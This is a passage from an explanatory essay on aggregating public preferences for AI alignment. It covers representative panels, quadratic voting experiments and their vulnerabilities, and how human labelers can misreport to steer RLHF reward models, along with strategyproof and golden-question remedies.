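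Sana and colleagues conclude that more representative feedback makes models follow the public's values more closely, but there is reason to doubt that this explains most of the panel's lead. They prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so the panel and the weighted data represent the same population on average. Yet the panel's model scored 0.45 points higher than the weighted one, while weighting itself added only 0.08 points. Some of that smaller gain may have another cause, because the weighted version also stopped people who supplied more comparisons from having more influence.

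The panel's model may have done better because it repeated its training data more. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times, the model for PRISM's US sample about 12 times, and the others twice. Models with more repetition scored higher. When the researchers retrained the first two models for fewer steps, their order stayed the same, but the panel's model still trained on each comparison about 12 times. The researchers also used only one panel, so its 145 members might have been unusual by chance. Training a model on data from 145 people chosen at random, without quotas, would be a useful check.

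Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 from the United Kingdom, but the panel still beat PRISM's US sample on principles that Americans had written. The quotas covered each attribute separately, so a panel could have the right number of women and of people over 65 but too few women over 65. GPT-5.2 did all the judging, so it isn't known whether Americans would prefer the panel's model.

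### Who writes the questions

Even a perfectly representative group can answer only the questions it is asked. According to AI Digest's summary of *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026), developers make three choices before anyone votes on a moral question: which features of a case people can vote on, who votes, and how to word the question. The first choice matters because, as in the kidney surveys, people can't give weight to a feature that the researchers left out.

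OpenAI made all three choices in its survey. It selected the principles it considered open to disagreement and had models write the responses. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the six ready-made criteria may have influenced what participants wrote afterwards. Letting participants add criteria reduces this problem, but OpenAI then used language models to judge which additions were too vague, too subjective or off topic.

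In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that AI systems determine what counts as a harm or a benefit, often by reducing a contested idea to a technical category that is hard to challenge. Adding more people to a survey doesn't help if its categories exclude what they want to say.

The surveys described here asked only how a model should respond once it has been built. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists other points in development where the public could have a say, including whether to build a system for a particular purpose at all, what data to collect and what the system should optimise.

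### When people agree on a principle but not on a case

One objection to surveys about principles is that people may agree on a rule only because each of them understands it differently. The best evidence for this comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, in which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) recorded the values that each of 1,500 PRISM participants mentioned in short written instructions for an ideal model.

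Truthfulness was the most popular value, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Most people who wanted truthfulness only used words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained further, some wanted the model to present all sides and let users decide, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed research. A few wanted it to give unpopular claims that they thought other people were suppressing. A model answering a question about vaccine safety can't treat every view equally and also follow the expert consensus.

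Other values divided people. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed views. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 106 wanted them and 38 opposed them. Many people also attached conditions that a pairwise comparison can't record, for example that a model should sound human only if the user asks it to.

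The percentages are rough. Participants wrote about 40 words on average, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. PRISM participants rated factual accuracy as very important when asked about it directly. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the instructions agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since few people explained what they meant by truthfulness, the study can't show how common each meaning is.

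People may also fail to recognise a value they share when they see it in a response. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most mistakes. These users lacked knowledge rather than disagreeing about values, and neither a vote on principles nor a pairwise comparison would fix that.

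When OpenAI's participants ranked particular responses, their rankings largely matched the automated ones on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements were in a few subjects. This suggests that general principles are a reasonable guide to many ordinary cases, and that developers should collect opinions on specific cases where the principles are most contested.

Defenders of written criteria can also reply that disagreement is easier to handle when people can see it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that developers should combine people's preferences by an explicit procedure, because others can then audit, debate and adjust it. A rubric lets people do this for a single prompt. Someone who objects to telling parents to express unconditional love can delete that criterion and recalculate the scores. GPT-5 Chat then meets two of the three remaining criteria and GPT-5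 Thinking meets all three, so their ranking doesn't depend on the disputed criterion.

The same rubric also has problems that a single score would not show. Under the rubric, the model should avoid personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would consider that affirmation a moral opinion, although the core rubrics are supposed to contain only compatible criteria. GPT-5 Chat received credit for the affirmation, but its sample wording left a blank for the parent to fill in with the family's belief. Without that credit, its score would fall from 50% to 25%.

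Anyone can raise these objections because OpenAI published the rubric and both responses. But there are 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, so few people will check more than a small sample, and those who find a mistake have no vote on whether OpenAI corrects it.

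## Quadratic voting on issues and on model behaviour

Participants in OpenAI's CoVal survey could rate every criterion at 10 at no cost. Quadratic voting charges people more for expressing stronger opinions. Casting $n$ votes on an issue costs $n^2$, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. People can vote for or against a proposal, and the side with more votes wins.

### Why the price is squared

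In the original version, people pay for votes with money. Suppose winning is worth $u$ to someone, and each extra vote raises the chance of winning by $p$. The expected gain from casting $v$ votes is

$$G(v)=p\,u\,v-v^2$$

One more vote adds $pu$ to the expected benefit and about $2v$ to the cost. The person should keep buying until the two are equal, at $v=pu/2$. If $p$ is the same for everyone, someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes.

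In the running example, 60 people prefer response A by 1 unit of utility and 40 prefer B by 3. Let one unit be worth $1, let each vote raise the chosen response's chance of winning by two percentage points, and let $v$ votes cost $v^2$ cents. A vote is then worth 2 cents to each of the 60, who buy one each, and 6 cents to each of the 40, who buy three each. B wins by 120 votes to 60, which matches the total utilities.

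Other prices don't have this effect. If every vote cost the same, anyone who valued a vote above its price would buy as many as possible, and everyone else would buy none. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$, someone who cared three times as much as another voter would buy only 1.7 times as many votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that only a quadratic price leads to the outcome with the highest total utility. The organiser divides each person's payment among the other voters, so nobody can raise their own refund by voting differently.

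The proof assumes that everyone agrees on how likely a vote is to matter. If the forty think a vote is a third as likely to matter as the sixty do, everyone buys one vote and A wins 60 to 40. Charging money also gives more influence to people who have more money to spare.

### Paying with credits

The survey version gives everyone the same number of credits instead of charging money, and the credits have no other use. With only one issue, nobody has a reason to save any. If each person has 100 credits, each casts ten votes and A wins by 600 to 400, as in an ordinary majority vote.

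Strength of preference starts to matter when there is a second issue. Suppose people also vote on whether the model should write in paragraphs (C) or bullet points (D). The sixty prefer C by 3 units, and the forty prefer D by 1. If a vote is equally likely to matter on either issue, a person with 100 credits does best by casting

$$v_k=10\cdot\frac{u_k}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}$$

votes on issue $k$. Allowing fractions of a vote, this gives:

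| Issue | Each of the sixty | Each of the forty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3.2 votes for A | 9.5 votes for B | B wins, 379 to 190 |
| C or D | 9.5 votes for C | 3.2 votes for D | C wins, 569 to 126 |

Each group wins the issue it cares about more, and both winners have the higher total utility.

But if someone's preferences on both issues became ten times as strong, the formula would give the same votes. Votes in this version show how a person ranks issues against each other, but not how strongly that person feels compared with other people. Suppose the forty prefer D by 9 units, and the sixty prefer C by only a third of a unit. The forty now feel more strongly than the sixty about both issues, but they spend most of their credits on D. A beats B by 569 to 126, even though B would still give twice as much total utility.

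### Comparing votes with behaviour

Votes in a survey usually decide nothing, so the theory gives people no reason to answer honestly. The survey version needs evidence that votes predict what people do. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, collected some from 3,551 American adults in October 2018. They asked about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three formats:

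- Likert items, which asked whether people favoured or opposed a policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little
- the same items, each followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, on a five-point scale
- quadratic voting, with 100 credits to spend across the ten policies.

For the second format, the researchers multiplied the two answers together.

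Participants then had a chance to win $100 and could pledge part of it to a group that campaigned on gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took part in two more tests. In the first, they decided how much of another possible prize to give to a fellow participant, and could change the amount after learning that this person supported immigration and opposed gun control. In the second, they could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers measured how much they wrote.

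For each format, the researchers estimated how much behaviour changed between the lowest and highest possible answers, in standard deviations. The table shows the differences between formats, with standard errors in brackets.

| Behaviour | Quadratic voting vs. Likert | Likert plus importance vs. Likert | Quadratic voting vs. Likert plus importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.38 (0.14) |
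| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.17 (0.14) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.05 (0.28) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| Cut in gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) | −0.06 (0.35) |
| Cut in gift, as a share | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.49 (0.37) |

Donations on gun control had a standard deviation of $33.50, so the gap in donations between the strongest supporters and opponents was about $20 wider with quadratic voting than with Likert items. Adding the importance question widened the gap by about $7.

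The last column is the most relevant to choosing between quadratic voting and the simpler importance question. Quadratic voting is clearly ahead only for donations on gun control. When Cavaillé and colleagues combined the results, it was ahead on the two donation tests (p = 0.004), but the difference on the later tests could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The size of the lead also depends on how the researchers scaled the answers. Few people cast more than seven votes on an issue, so the researchers treated seven as the top of the scale. If they had used ten, the highest number possible, every estimate for quadratic voting would have been 43% larger with the same answers. This measure favours formats in which few people give extreme answers. Comparing correlations between answers and behaviour would have been fairer. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise grew roughly in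 proportion to the signal.

Quadratic voting seems to separate people whom Likert items group together. Most participants strongly supported equal pay for women on the Likert scale. With quadratic voting, the people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women, who would benefit directly.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. About 3,200 registered American voters gave their views on ten policies, then said which issues they wanted information on so that they could take action. People who gave the most supportive Likert answer wanted information 42% of the time. With quadratic voting, the figure was lower for people who cast three votes in favour and higher for those who cast four or more. This is weaker evidence than a donation because ticking a box is free.

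Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that the importance question may be enough for less politicised issues, where fewer people give extreme answers out of party loyalty. Many questions about model behaviour, such as how long responses should be, are probably less politicised in this way. Participants also answered the same ten questions again after four months. Those answers could show whether votes are more repeatable than ratings, but the main article reports only that using the later answers didn't change the results.

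Measuring strength of preference may also have little effect on decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave about 25 Brisbane city councillors reports on residents' views, based on either quadratic voting or Likert items. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely with either type of report. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest difference, and councillors may have voted as their parties wanted.

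### Donations and the size of the budget

In 2021, researchers at the University of Illinois checked survey answers against donations more directly. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab, they ran two experiments in which online workers answered using either Likert items or quadratic voting. Workers were asked which social causes deserved government spending in one experiment, and which aspects of watching a video mattered most in the other. They then said how much of a possible $35 prize they would keep and how much they would donate to each option.

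Answers from quadratic voting matched the donations significantly better than Likert answers did. Medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones. One likely reason is that people can only cast whole votes. Someone with nine credits who casts two votes on each of two issues has one credit left for everything else, so most of their weaker preferences go unrecorded.

The donation task may have favoured quadratic voting because, unlike Likert items, both ask people to divide a limited sum among the same options. Cavaillé's letter-writing test avoids this problem. In that test, quadratic voting was clearly better than Likert items on abortion but not on the minimum wage.

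In a third experiment, the researchers tried a fixed budget with a constant price per vote, and a squared price with no budget. Neither differed significantly from Likert items, and the lab concludes that quadratic voting needs both the squared price and the budget. The results are preliminary, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a constant price could show no significant difference from Likert items and still work almost as well as a squared one. To show that squaring matters, the researchers would need to compare the two prices directly.

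### Voting on how a model should behave

Researchers have also used quadratic voting to ask people how AI models should behave. For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues built a website where people discuss a question with a chatbot, then with each other, and then vote. They recruited 183 people with visual impairments or from the Global South, groups they considered underserved. The question was how an image generator should handle stereotypes when a prompt, such as "a nurse helping a CEO", doesn't say what the people look like.

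Participants divided tokens among four options: keep the current model, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests. The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or a weighted ranking. Within each method, either everyone had the same number of tokens or 20% of the participants held 80% of the tokens.

Quadratic voting greatly reduces the advantage of holding more tokens. Suppose 20 people have 400 tokens each and 80 people have 25 each. If votes are proportional to tokens, the smaller group controls 80% of the votes. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option under quadratic voting, each person in the smaller group casts 20 votes and each person in the larger group casts 5, so each group casts 400 votes in total.

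Among the 102 participants whose token shares the paper lists, about 15% of tokens went to using more information about the user with quadratic voting, compared with about 27% in the weighted ranking. The difference was significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.02), but not when the researchers allowed the effect of the voting method to depend on the token distribution (p = 0.11). According to the abstract, different voting rules produced different winners, but in these token shares, tracking and applying users' preferences received the largest average share in all four groups.

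Participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer than the ranking on a five-point scale (p = 0.04). They also found it more meaningful for expressing their views when everyone had equal tokens. However, they rated it lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy. The researchers analysed more than 20 ratings, so at least one would probably pass the usual threshold for significance by chance, and the fairness result needs to be replicated.

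In a second experiment, reported in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) asked 114 Americans how a model should interpret political videos. They showed participants GPT-4's account of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate and collected their votes on the same website. The weighted method here let people divide tokens among the options, with each additional vote taking the same number of tokens. The table shows the average share of tokens each option received.

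| Voting method and tokens | Keep the current model | Give more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

More specific facts ranked first in every group. The abstract states that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but these figures don't support that, since even the largest gap in support for more facts, 43% against 33%, is only about 1.4 standard errors.

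The voting rules had more effect on how people felt about the process. Participants worried less about unexpected outcomes with quadratic voting and equal tokens, and those with equal tokens rated political equality 0.81 points higher. But average satisfaction was highest with quadratic voting and unequal tokens, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 to 3.96 in the other three groups.

Both experiments asked about a single decision. People who hardly cared about it had no other issue to save their tokens for, so they could cast as many votes as people who cared a lot. The experiments therefore can't show whether quadratic voting protects a minority with strong views. A better test would let people spend one budget on several unrelated decisions about a model.

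Some participants also doubted that developers would carry out their decisions. None of the studies described here trained a model on quadratic votes, and nobody seems to have published one that did. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles the public voted on without a budget. *VPO* (2024) proposes a way to train on the number of ordinary votes each response receives.

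### Trading votes and opening extra accounts

Quadratic voting isn't strategyproof, even when people act alone. Georgescu and colleagues show that when several options compete, a voter can sometimes gain by giving a second choice more votes than a favourite. They consider collusion a more serious problem, because each person's first votes on an issue use the fewest credits.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each care about a different project. Each has 100 credits, enough to cast ten votes for their own project. If both instead spend 50 credits on each project, they each cast about 7.1 votes per project, and each project gets 14.1 votes. This trade gives both voters 41% more influence for the same number of credits.

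A majority can use similar coordination to defeat a minority. In the two-issue example, the sixty win on C and lose on A. If they all agree to spend 50 credits on each issue, they cast 424 votes on each. The forty can cast at most 400 votes on an issue, even if they spend all their credits on it, so the sixty win both. But this would be difficult to organise among labelers who don't know one another or what else is on the ballot.

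*DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out that quadratic voting can also make bribery cheaper. One person would need 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes, while 100 people could cast one vote each for a total of 100 credits. How much a briber saves depends on what people charge for their votes.

Someone who can open extra accounts doesn't need accomplices. Splitting 100 credits among four accounts of 25 doubles the number of votes from 10 to 20, and in general $n$ accounts multiply it by $\sqrt{n}$. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied this in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. Charging a fee $c$ for each account doesn't solve the problem. An attacker with $a$ tokens does best by leaving $c$ tokens in each account after paying the fee, which gives

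$$\frac{a}{2c}\cdot\sqrt{c}=\frac{a}{2\sqrt{c}}$$

votes in total. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of 1, that is 5,000 votes, compared with 100 for an honest voter. Doubling the attacker's tokens doubles the votes, so the squared price no longer limits large holders at all. When Bennett and colleagues applied quadratic voting to 50 past proposals from five of these organisations, they found that splitting accounts would have multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039.

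These results apply less directly to surveys. When every participant gets a new budget, a second account doubles someone's influence, just as it would in an ordinary poll. A developer who hires labelers can check their identities, which Bennett and colleagues also consider necessary. An open website would need other defences. *New Online Communities* (2023) proposes using machine learning to detect linked accounts from voting patterns, and describes earlier proposals to give less weight to votes from members of the same group. Such discounting could also penalise people who honestly agree.

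### Mental effort and the choice of questions

Quadratic voting takes more work than rating each issue separately. In the experiment by Quarfoot and colleagues, people spent 132 seconds on quadratic voting, compared with 102 seconds on Likert items. The quadratic voters also watched a 90-second introduction. They changed their answers an average of about five times, compared with once in the Likert group, and rated the experience slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5. Completion rates were similar, at 65% and 68%. In Cavaillé's study, however, 6% of people dropped out of quadratic voting, compared with 1% for the other formats.

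Quarfoot and colleagues see the extra revisions as a sign that people thought harder about their priorities. But some revisions may have been made just to use up leftover credits. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, perhaps because they spent those credits on subjects they had no opinion about. The researchers suggest allowing fractional votes or letting people save unused credits for later.

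A harder problem is that the result on one issue depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the organiser of the two-issue vote adds a third question, about how the model discusses religion. The forty care about it by 9 units and the sixty not at all. Each of the forty now casts 3.1 votes for B, down from 9.5, and A wins by 190 to 126, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. An organiser could defeat a minority this way by adding a question it cares about even more.

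Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding an option doesn't change which of two existing options is ahead, assuming people don't take votes away from the existing options. A fixed budget may force them to do so. Cavaillé and colleagues argue that it can be useful for results to depend on which issues are listed, because this pushes researchers to choose a set that reflects real trade-offs. Their argument works for government spending, where money for one program is unavailable for another, but it is less convincing for model behaviour, since a model can often cite its sources and avoid flattery at the same time.

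The same problem would affect training data. A labeler can't sensibly spread one budget over thousands of pairs of responses, so a developer would probably use small batches, perhaps with 100 credits for every ten pairs. Correcting a serious mistake would get about three votes if the other nine pairs contained equally serious mistakes, but could get nearly ten if they contained only trivial typos. The developer would have to repeat some pairs across many batches to put the votes on a common scale.

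## Labelers who misreport to steer the model

Vote budgets discourage exaggeration, but most preference data is collected without them. A labeler can sometimes influence a model by answering falsely, and how well this works depends on how the developer combines the answers.

Suppose a developer asks five people how cautious a model should be, and they want levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. If the developer sets the model to the average, its level is 3.8. The person who wants 9 can report 19 instead, which raises the average to 5.8. The person who wants 1 can respond by reporting −9, which brings it back to 3.8, but now two of the five answers are false. A scale that stops at 10 would limit the problem, since a report of 10 raises the average only to 4.

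If the developer uses the median, or middle answer, the level is 3, and it stays at 3 when the last person reports 19. That person can move the median only by reporting less than 3, which lowers it. Nobody else can gain from a false answer either, because it would leave the median unchanged or move it away from the level they want. The economist Hervé Moulin published the general result in 1980, assuming that people like a level less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that, under this assumption, even a group that coordinates its answers can't make all its members better off.

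The median is strategyproof because it ignores how far away the other answers are. It also minimises total harm if the harm to each person is proportional to the distance from their ideal, so strategyproofness then requires no sacrifice. But if being six levels off is 36 times as bad as being one level off, the average is the better choice, and using the median for its strategyproofness means accepting more total harm.

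### Lying in a comparison

Labelers can also mislead a reward model with comparisons. In the earlier story example, 60 of 100 people rank blunt criticism first, mixed feedback second and pure praise last. The reward model still scores mixed feedback highest, because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and blunt criticism wins 60%.

If 21 of the 60 claim to prefer praise to mixed feedback, mixed feedback beats praise 79% of the time instead of always. Its average win rate falls to 59.5%, and blunt criticism comes first. The 21 get their favourite response by lying about the two they like less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier research that found this incentive to misreport in reward models, which follow the Borda count.

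### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Choosing a different voting rule won't remove the problem completely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in 1973–1975, according to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026). Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, when people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Either the rule always picks the same person's favourite, or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

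The theorem's assumption of at least three possible winners holds in AI training, since a language model can write far more than three responses. But people may not hold every possible ranking, which the theorem also assumes. In the caution example, nobody likes levels 1 and 9 but hates level 5, so the theorem doesn't rule out the median. Preferences over whole responses are less orderly, because responses differ in many ways at once.

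A language model can also give different responses at random instead of always picking one winner. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that involve chance. If people can hold any ranking, a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of two types of rule. One type depends on only one person's ranking, and the other only ever chooses between the same two options.

The theorem doesn't cover payments to labelers, which can sometimes make honest answers their best strategy. It also doesn't show that labelers could work out which false answers would get them the result they want. The 21 people in the story example would need to know how everyone else was likely to answer and how the reward model combines the answers, and labelers normally know neither.

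### One strategic labeler

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who know enough to misreport effectively. In their model, $k$ labelers each answer $n$ fixed comparisons. As in conjoint analysis, labeler $i$ values a response at a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\theta_i$. An honest labeler's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with these weights. A strategic labeler answers as if their weights were $\tilde\theta_i$ instead. The developer wants the policy that gives labelers the highest average utility.

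Let $U_i$ be labeler $i$'s utility from the finished policy, and let $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ be everyone else's answers. Training is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\text{answers from } \theta_i,\ \mathcal{D}_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\text{answers from } \tilde\theta_i,\ \mathcal{D}_{-i})\big]$$

for every labeler, every false set of weights and every set of answers from the others. It is approximately strategyproof if lying can't raise anyone's expected utility by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

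This definition compares false preferences with true ones, rather than comparing individual answers, because honest answers contain mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A to B by 1 unit picks B 27% of the time. If that person noticed they had picked B by accident and changed it to A, the label would represent their preference better, yet a definition based on single labels could count the change as manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted to distinguish strategic lying from this kind of correction.

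The definition still covers exaggeration. If the same person picks A every time, their preference will look much stronger than 1 unit in the data. Comparisons can therefore show how strongly people feel only if people don't hide their hesitation.

In one of the paper's examples, one labeler cares only about one feature, say detail, and a second cares only about another, say warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both labelers answer honestly, A wins with a total utility of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first labeler's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect whoever is worst off.

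A single labeler can do much more damage by pretending to care about something that matters to nobody. Suppose nine labelers each value response A at 1, and a tenth values only response B, at 0.1. Response B also rhymes, which no one cares about. If the tenth labeler claims to value the rhyme at 10, B seems to beat A by 10 to 9, and total utility falls from 9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all the achievable utility in this way. The loss has no upper limit if preferences can be arbitrarily strong.

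This worst case can happen only if the method estimates each labeler's preferences separately, adds them up, and lets one person claim to care as much as everyone else combined. A developer could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall strength, and the nine would then easily outvote the tenth. But rescaling doesn't make the method strategyproof. In the two-labeler example, the lie about warmth still works, with B ahead 0.53 to 0.50.

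### The cost of ruling out lies

A developer could require full strategyproofness, but that can greatly reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total utility, where $k$ is the number of labelers.

Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing any one labeler's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while choosing the shared second choice gives 9.9. A strategyproof method can't reliably find this compromise, because if it did, labelers could gain by pretending to dislike the second choice.

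The proof uses Gibbard's extended theorem, so it assumes that labelers could hold any ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues find additional strategyproof rules by assuming that people value responses by adding up weighted features. One of these rules draws a labeler at random for each decision and makes the choice that labeler would make. Labelers gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only when they are drawn, and then they want the rule to follow their real preferences.

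In the running example, 60 people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 3, so this rule gives A 60% of the time. That leaves people 6 units worse off in total than a coin toss would, whereas always choosing B would leave them 30 units better off. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, but it was limited in the four real datasets they examined, on kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which direction was better.

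They also prove that ordinary RLHF can have the same protection against lying. This requires that each labeler always give the same answer to the same comparison. The finished model must also choose between pairs of responses like those the labelers saw, picking each response as often as the reward model predicts it would win. The model then benefits each person, on average, as much as copying a randomly drawn labeler would. The story example doesn't meet the second condition, because the developer gives users only the highest-scoring response. RLHF with a small $\beta$ also pushes a model towards high-scoring responses instead of matching the win rates, so this protection probably doesn't apply to most deployed models.

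### Taking the median of people's weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded answers most probable.) The algorithm estimates each labeler's weights separately and draws a region of uncertainty around each estimate. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labelers. The medians depend on where the true weights lie within these regions, so the algorithm picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all the medians the regions allow.

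The algorithm depends on the policy being able to adjust each feature independently, for instance by making responses warmer without making them longer. The best policy then increases every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and reduces every feature with a negative one. A labeler who likes warmth therefore gains nothing by exaggerating that preference or by claiming to dislike warmth. If warmth and length always rose together, a labeler could gain by lying about length to influence warmth. Features of real text are often correlated, so this condition may be hard to satisfy.

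If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof. But it has to estimate them from noisy answers, which leaves a small incentive to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that labeler $i$ can gain is about

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the labeler's comparisons provide good information about every policy that training might produce. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves the possible gain. Labelers may still exaggerate preferences they really hold, so that noise doesn't reverse them, but the paper proves that this doesn't weaken its guarantee on average utility.

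That guarantee limits how far average utility falls below the best possible level:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^*\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as more labelers take part, but the second grows unless each one also answers more questions. With 10 features, 100 labelers and $\kappa^*=1$, bringing the second term down to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons per labeler. The bound describes the worst case, so the algorithm might need far fewer. The preprint has no experiments to check this.

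The algorithm also discards most of the information about how strongly people feel. When it can set each feature independently, it in effect takes a majority vote on whether to increase or reduce each one. If a single feature separates A from B in the running example, the sixty give it a weight of 1 and the forty a weight of −3. The median is 1, which selects A, while the average is −0.6, which selects B. Adding more labelers in the same proportions doesn't change either number. The algorithm can therefore approach the highest total utility only if the median weight is close to the average, as it is when opinions are spread symmetrically around the average.

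### Careless answers and hidden test questions

Most paid labelers probably care less about steering a model than about finishing quickly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that, without monitoring, even people with no bad intentions will drift towards random answers to save effort. Fujisawa (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, reports substantial noise in a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and removing the labels that seemed wrong improved the models trained on it. The noise could come from carelessness, honest disagreement or lies.

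Random answers make preferences look weaker than they are. If a labeler would pick the better response 90% of the time when paying attention, but answers half the questions at random, the rate falls to 70%, and the fitted gap between the two responses' scores falls from 2.2 to 0.85. The better response still scores higher, so a developer can compensate by collecting more data. A shortcut such as always picking the longer response is worse, because more of this data would teach the reward model to favour length.

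Companies can check for carelessness by hiding golden questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary ones. Suppose a labeler earns a $10 bonus for getting at least 16 of 20 golden questions right. A labeler who answers each one correctly 90% of the time has a 96% chance of earning the bonus. That chance falls to 24% if the same labeler tosses a coin half the time, and to 0.6% if they always guess.

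*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding test questions helps less than one might expect. With 2,000 questions and a pass mark of 80%, a labeler who is right 82% of the time will almost certainly pass, and so has little reason to try harder. More questions let labelers aim closer to the pass mark, and the company has to adjust the mark and the bonus to keep their effort up. Under the paper's assumptions, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions cuts that loss by a little more than half.

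Good golden questions have clear answers and look like the rest of the task. Liu and colleagues look for candidates among pairs where an existing reward model is very confident which response people will prefer. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

They then tested the method with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They compared golden questions with a standard attention check, which tells people to select a particular option. For each type of check, they split people into those who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on ordinary questions between the two groups was larger with golden questions. This shows that golden questions are better at identifying careful labelers, but it does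 not show that paying a bonus for answering them correctly makes labelers more careful.

Golden questions are much less useful against deliberate steering, because a labeler can answer the obvious questions correctly and lie on the contested ones, where no answer is clearly right. Choosing test questions by a reward model's confidence could also penalise careful labelers whose tastes differ from those the model learned earlier.

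Some tasks have correct answers that arrive later. Hao and Duan consider a navigation company that asks drivers which of two traffic reports is right, then checks with road sensors. Their method gives labelers more weight as their answers turn out to be accurate, and they prove that this makes honesty the best strategy for labelers who want influence. The median does worse here because it never gives more weight to the most accurate person. But the method requires a later check, and there is none for judgments such as whether a condolence letter was too formal.

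### Paying people to agree

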